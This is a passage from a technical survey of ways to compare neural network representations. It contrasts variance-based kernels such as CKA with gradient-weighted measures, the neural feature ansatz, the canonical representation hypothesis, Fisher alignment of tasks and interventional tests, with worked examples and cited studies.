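The broadest evidence from language models comes from Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They formed 276 pairs from 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including each model paired with itself. For each pair, they computed linear CKA on 1,000 general texts and averaged it over all combinations of layers. The scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. The pairs then played four games that reward cooperation and did four creative tasks together.

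In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave its first letter and a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word. After adjusting for each model's general tendencies, the predicted number of correct guesses was 66.2% higher at the highest observed CKA than at the lowest. Cooperation also increased with similarity in the other games, including one where both players gained by contributing to a common fund. Novelty fell as similarity increased in all four creative tasks, although the size and statistical significance of the drop varied. The main results held after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance. Similarity in the early layers was the best predictor.

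Small-sample bias can't easily explain these results, because Potter and colleagues found the same trends with a bias-corrected CKA. But the averaged score is hard to interpret. It includes pairs of different layers, so a model can score below 1 when compared with itself. The lowest score was between two sizes of the same model, Gemma 3. A few dominant inputs or directions could produce such a low score even if the two models otherwise had much in common.

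The results are also correlational. One can change a network's CKA with other networks without changing its answers, so a high CKA cannot itself make two models cooperate. It may instead indicate something that does affect their answers, which Potter and colleagues suggest is shared knowledge of words and their meanings.

Hidden activations can be useful for prediction even though the function a network computes does not determine them. When Armenta compared methods for detecting images altered to fool a network, the activations of the second-to-last layer beat the proposed function-based measure with five of six detectors and on all 16 types of attack.

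## What does the covariance of gradients add?

The preactivation kernel records how a layer arranges its inputs, but not which parts of that arrangement affect the output. The gradient of the output with respect to the preactivations measures this. For a network with one output f, it is a list with one number per neuron,

g(x) = ∂f/∂z(x),

where each number is the rate at which the output changes if that neuron's preactivation changes slightly and the rest of the layer stays fixed. The gradient covariance is

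G = (1/P) Σₓ g(x)g(x)ᵀ.

Like C, G has one row and one column per neuron, but its formula doesn't subtract the average gradient. If we move the preactivations a small distance ε along a unit vector d, the average squared change in the output is about ε²dᵀGd.

Suppose two neurons have the preactivations 10u₁ + u₂ and 10u₁ − u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the patterns from the earlier examples. The output is half their difference, which is u₂, so the gradient is (½, −½) on every input.

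| Direction | Variance | Mean squared gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons rise together | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| One rises as the other falls | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first direction accounts for 99% of the variance but does not affect the output, even though the output depends on both neurons. A second network with u₃ in place of u₂ has an unrelated output, but the CKA between the two layers is again 0.9999 because of the strong direction they share.

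G alone doesn't separate these networks either, because it is the same in both. We have to combine it with the preactivations, for instance by replacing ZᵀZ with the weighted kernel ZᵀGZ. This kernel is u₂u₂ᵀ for the first network and u₃u₃ᵀ for the second, so their CKA falls to 0. The weighted kernel also stays the same when we copy or rescale ReLU neurons or add unused ones, while these changes can greatly alter ZᵀZ without changing the network's function. Rescaling a neuron changes its preactivation and gradient by reciprocal factors, and an unused neuron has zero gradient.

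In trained networks too, a direction's variance may not match its effect on the output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of the 768 dimensions in the language model GPT-2 held 90% of the residual stream's variance after block 3, but that keeping only the high-variance directions ruined the model's predictions. The paper defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, and reports that average sensitivity is about equal in all directions. It concludes that importance is spread widely, but by its own definition importance would then be about as concentrated as variance. The experiment shows that low-variance directions matter, but the formula doesn't explain why.

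The separation was only partial in a model that reconstructs the directions of neutrinos. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) computed the axis to which the predicted direction was most sensitive. This axis had cosines of 0.62 and 0.52 with the two directions of greatest variance, so about two thirds of its squared length lay in the plane they span.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) combines both kinds of information. It first rescales a layer's activations so that every direction has the same variance, then uses gradients to drop the directions that have little or no effect on the next layer.

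Gradients can also help where H shows nothing, as in modular addition. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* found that a group of leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel began to match waves in the sum and difference of the two numbers at about the time the network grokked. But the activation kernel is one term of the tangent kernel, so part of this signal may not need gradients.

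### The neural feature ansatz

Weighting by gradients would be unnecessary if training already strengthened the directions that the output uses. The neural feature ansatz is a conjecture of this kind, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues based on experiments. Let a be the input to a layer with weights W, so that z = Wa. The ansatz is

WᵀW ∝ (1/P) Σₓ ∇ₐf(x)∇ₐf(x)ᵀ,

where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the output with respect to a. The left side shows how much the layer amplifies each direction of its input, because the squared length of Wd is dᵀWᵀWd. The right side, the average gradient outer product, shows how strongly the output responds to each direction. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measure the agreement by the cosine between the two matrices.

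The chain rule gives ∇ₐf = Wᵀg, so the right side of the ansatz equals WᵀGW. Apart from constants, the entry of H for two inputs is a(x)ᵀWᵀWa(x′), and the entry of the weighted kernel is a(x)ᵀWᵀGWa(x′). If the ansatz held exactly, the two kernels would be proportional, and weighting by gradients would not change any CKA score.

The two-neuron network violates the ansatz. Its inputs are u₁ and u₂, and the rows of W are (10, 1) and (10, −1), so WᵀW is diagonal with entries 200 and 2. The output depends only on u₂, so the average gradient outer product is diagonal with entries 0 and 1. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.01.

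### Does the ansatz constrain the weights?

Suppose that W is invertible and the ansatz holds exactly, so that WᵀW = cWᵀGW for some constant c. Multiplying by the inverse of Wᵀ on the left and the inverse of W on the right gives

I = cG.

The ansatz is then equivalent to the preactivation gradients being equally strong, on average, in every direction.

The condition no longer involves W, which makes the ansatz look less informative. If G stayed a multiple of the identity when we replaced W with a random invertible matrix, the ansatz would hold for the random matrix as well. The output would respond most to the directions that W amplifies simply because W amplifies them. However, G may not stay a multiple of the identity, because changing W also changes the preactivations at which we evaluate the gradients.

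Beaglehole and colleagues instead attribute the agreement to an alignment between W and G. They call the matrix of products g(x)·g(x′) the preactivation tangent kernel, and G is the covariance of its features. They trained a network on a target that depends on only five input coordinates. The standard deviation of G's eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, so G was far from a multiple of the identity, but the cosine between the two sides of the ansatz was still 0.93. When they replaced G's eigenvectors with random ones and kept its eigenvalues, the cosine fell to 0.53.

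The cosine can be high even when G is not close to the identity. For example, let W be diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and G diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. The cosine between WᵀW and WᵀGW is above 0.9999, because the second diagonal entry is much smaller than the first in both matrices. If we swap the entries of G, the cosine drops to 0.71.

Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment. Each training example changes W by a multiple of g(x)a(x)ᵀ, so the weights grow towards preactivation directions with strong gradients. Let ΔW be the change from the starting weights, A the matrix whose columns are the layer's inputs, T the preactivation tangent kernel, and L a diagonal matrix of the loss's derivatives with respect to the outputs. At the start of training,

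(ΔW)ᵀΔW ∝ A L T L Aᵀ and (ΔW)ᵀG ΔW ∝ A L T² L Aᵀ.

The two expressions differ only by one power of T, and T has the same eigenvectors as T². Beaglehole's group proves that the cosine between the two expressions tends to 1 for a network with one very wide hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, under some conditions on the target. They also built datasets on which the cosine is low.

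So the objection holds when the proportionality is exact and W is invertible, but the high cosines in trained networks depend on a match between W and G that a random W would lack.

The objection also depends on the exponent. Many versions of the ansatz raise the average gradient outer product to a power α. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that α = 1/L for the first layer of a linear network with L layers of weights. The proof assumes training in very small steps and either balanced starting weights (W_ℓW_ℓᵀ = W_ℓ₊₁ᵀW_ℓ₊₁ for neighbouring layers) or weight decay, which balances them over time. Then (WᵀW)^L ∝ WᵀGW, and cancelling an invertible W from both ends leaves

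(WWᵀ)^(L−1) ∝ G.

With two or more layers, W no longer drops out.

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample to the ansatz for nonlinear networks. The function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) needs two hidden neurons, whose incoming weights form the identity matrix. For inputs spread evenly over a square centered at zero, the average gradient outer product has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, and no power of it is proportional to the identity. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero makes the ansatz exactly true without changing the function. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on a neuron that has no effect on the output.

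Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the conjecture with an identity. When training with weight decay λ has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero. Multiplying this condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(λP)) Σₓ ∇ₐℓ(x)a(x)ᵀ,

where ℓ(x) is the loss on input x. The formula pairs gradients with activations instead of pairing gradients with each other. To separate the two relations, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with nearly all inputs at the point (1, 1, 0, 0). There the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, while most of the weight has to go to x₃ and x₄ to fit the rare other inputs. The cosine with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the average gradient outer product and 0.994 for the new formula. The identity says nothing about networks without weight decay, and in image networks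 its two sides were only weakly correlated for most of training.

### When variance and gradients agree

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a broader set of relations, the canonical representation hypothesis. They use gradients of the loss instead of the output and consider three matrices on each side of W:

| | Layer's input, a | Preactivations, z |
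|---|---|---|
| Representation | average of aaᵀ | average of zzᵀ |
| Gradient | average of ∇ₐℓ∇ₐℓᵀ | average of ∇_zℓ∇_zℓᵀ |
| Weights | WᵀW | WWᵀ |

Under the hypothesis, the three matrices in each column are proportional to one another, which makes six alignments. The alignment between preactivations and their gradients matters most here. Where it holds, the directions with the most variance also affect the loss most, and the preactivation covariance already contains the information in the gradient covariance.

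The proposed cause is a balance between noise and weight decay. Training on random batches spreads the preactivations along the gradient directions, while weight decay shrinks every direction in proportion to its current variance. At equilibrium, directions with stronger gradients keep more variance. The proof assumes that the lengths of the activation and gradient vectors vary little between inputs, that the weights are at a local minimum, and that WᵀW and WWᵀ have stopped changing on average. Noise usually keeps the weights moving, so the last two conditions are hard to satisfy together. If all six alignments held exactly, W would only rotate its input, and every direction in use would have the same variance.

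Ziyin and colleagues measured each alignment as the correlation between corresponding entries of the two matrices, after scaling every vector to length 1 and subtracting the mean. All six alignments were strong in the last two layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the correlations passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. They also held in the hidden layers of fully connected networks with strong weight decay. With weak weight decay, only some held. The preactivation covariance still matched WWᵀ, and the gradient covariance of the layer's input still matched WᵀW. Early layers aligned less well than late ones. In a ResNet-18 trained without labels, representations and gradients matched well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones.

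When only one alignment holds on each side of W, the theory predicts power laws instead of proportionality. In a six-layer transformer, the eigenvalues of the representation covariance grew as the cube of those of the gradient covariance in the first layer, as the square in the second, and in proportion from the third layer on. Under the cubic law, a direction with twice the mean squared gradient has eight times the variance. The strong directions still matter most, but H exaggerates how much more they matter than the others.

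This result supports variance as a guide to what the network uses more than the GPT-2 result above does, and more than the finding by Li's group that removing the strongest directions of a language model had little effect. But the measurements differ. Ziyin's group used the outputs of single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, and scaled the vectors to length 1, which limits the influence of extreme inputs. A layer's variance remains an uncertain guide until someone has checked the alignment in that layer.

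### The same representations, different updates

Gradients of the loss also depend on the labels, which a representation might not reflect. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this limits every score that uses only representations, including CKA, RSA and SVCCA.

Consider training the readout of a fixed network. For one example, the gradient of the readout weights is the error e (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) times the activation a. A task's Fisher matrix is the average outer product of these gradients with themselves, so it records the directions in which the task's examples push the weights. The Fisher alignment of two tasks is the cosine between their Fisher matrices, and its numerator is the average of

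(a·a′)²(e·e′)²

over pairs of examples, one from each task. A representation score has access to the first factor but not the second.

Suppose one task is to tell indoor from outdoor scenes in a set of photographs, and another is to tell day from night in the same photographs. Each task has its own two outputs, so every e·e′ between the tasks is zero. Their Fisher alignment is therefore 0, while the alignment of the first task with itself is 1. Both comparisons use the same activations, so any score computed from activations alone, such as CKA, has the same value in both. No function of CKA can therefore determine the Fisher alignment.

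The theorem concerns the readout and requires tasks that share the same set of outputs. Representation scores can still be useful in practice. Among vision transformers fine-tuned on the same dataset, CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with the exact Fisher alignment. The weights into a hidden layer have gradients of the same product form, with the loss gradient on the preactivations in place of e, so comparing updates to these weights also requires gradient information.

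For a language model with 128,256 possible tokens, storing the error covariance alone would take about 61 gigabytes per task. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, multiplies random projections of a and e and averages the results, which reduces a task to 16 kilobytes. He used it on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which of several datasets would be the best one to fine-tune on for a given target. The table shows how often each score picked the best dataset:

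| Score | 100 text domains | Same prompt, different answer words |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 46.3% | 20% |
| Errors only | 41.3% | 72.2% |
| Fisher alignment | 45.7% | 66.7% |
| Chance | 4.2% | 20% |

In the second experiment, every prompt ended with the same words and only the required answer changed, for example from "Yes" or "No" to "True" or "False". The activations were therefore identical by design, and a score based on them could do no better than chance. On ordinary text, where the activations did vary, they predicted transfer about as well as the Fisher alignment. In these tests, gradients had a practical advantage over activations only when the tasks differed mainly in their labels.

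### Changes too large for a gradient

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a larger change can have a different effect. If a ReLU neuron has a preactivation of −1 on some input, its gradient there is zero, but raising the preactivation by 3 changes the activation from 0 to 2.

Large gradients can also mislead. Tansley and colleagues compare the function x₂ with x₂ + cos(n²x₁)/n. For n = 100 the two never differ by more than 0.01, but the second has a mean squared gradient of about 5,000 along x₁ and only 1 along x₂. Ranking the inputs by gradient covariance would make x₁ seem by far the more important.

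Language models show the first problem on a larger scale. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual-stream state after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed within certain regions, then changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. A gradient taken inside a region would understate how much the output changes when the state leaves that region.

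Testing larger changes requires an intervention, which means altering the layer's state by a chosen amount and running the rest of the network. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates the state in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and records the smallest angle at which the response near the end of the network passes a threshold. In the neutrino model, moving the state along the most sensitive axis changed the predicted direction, which confirmed the result from gradients. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) groups hidden neurons in image classifiers by their contributions to the output instead of by their activations, and uses the groups to steer that output.

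The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends measuring variance and behavioural effect separately for this reason. To test a direction from H or C, one can replace the state's component along it with the component from another real input, then compare the effect with the same swap along a random direction. Using real inputs keeps the size of the change realistic, although the combined state may be one that no input produces. In the two-neuron network, swapping the component along the direction with 99% of the variance never changes the output, while swapping the component along the other direction gives each input the output of the input it was swapped with.
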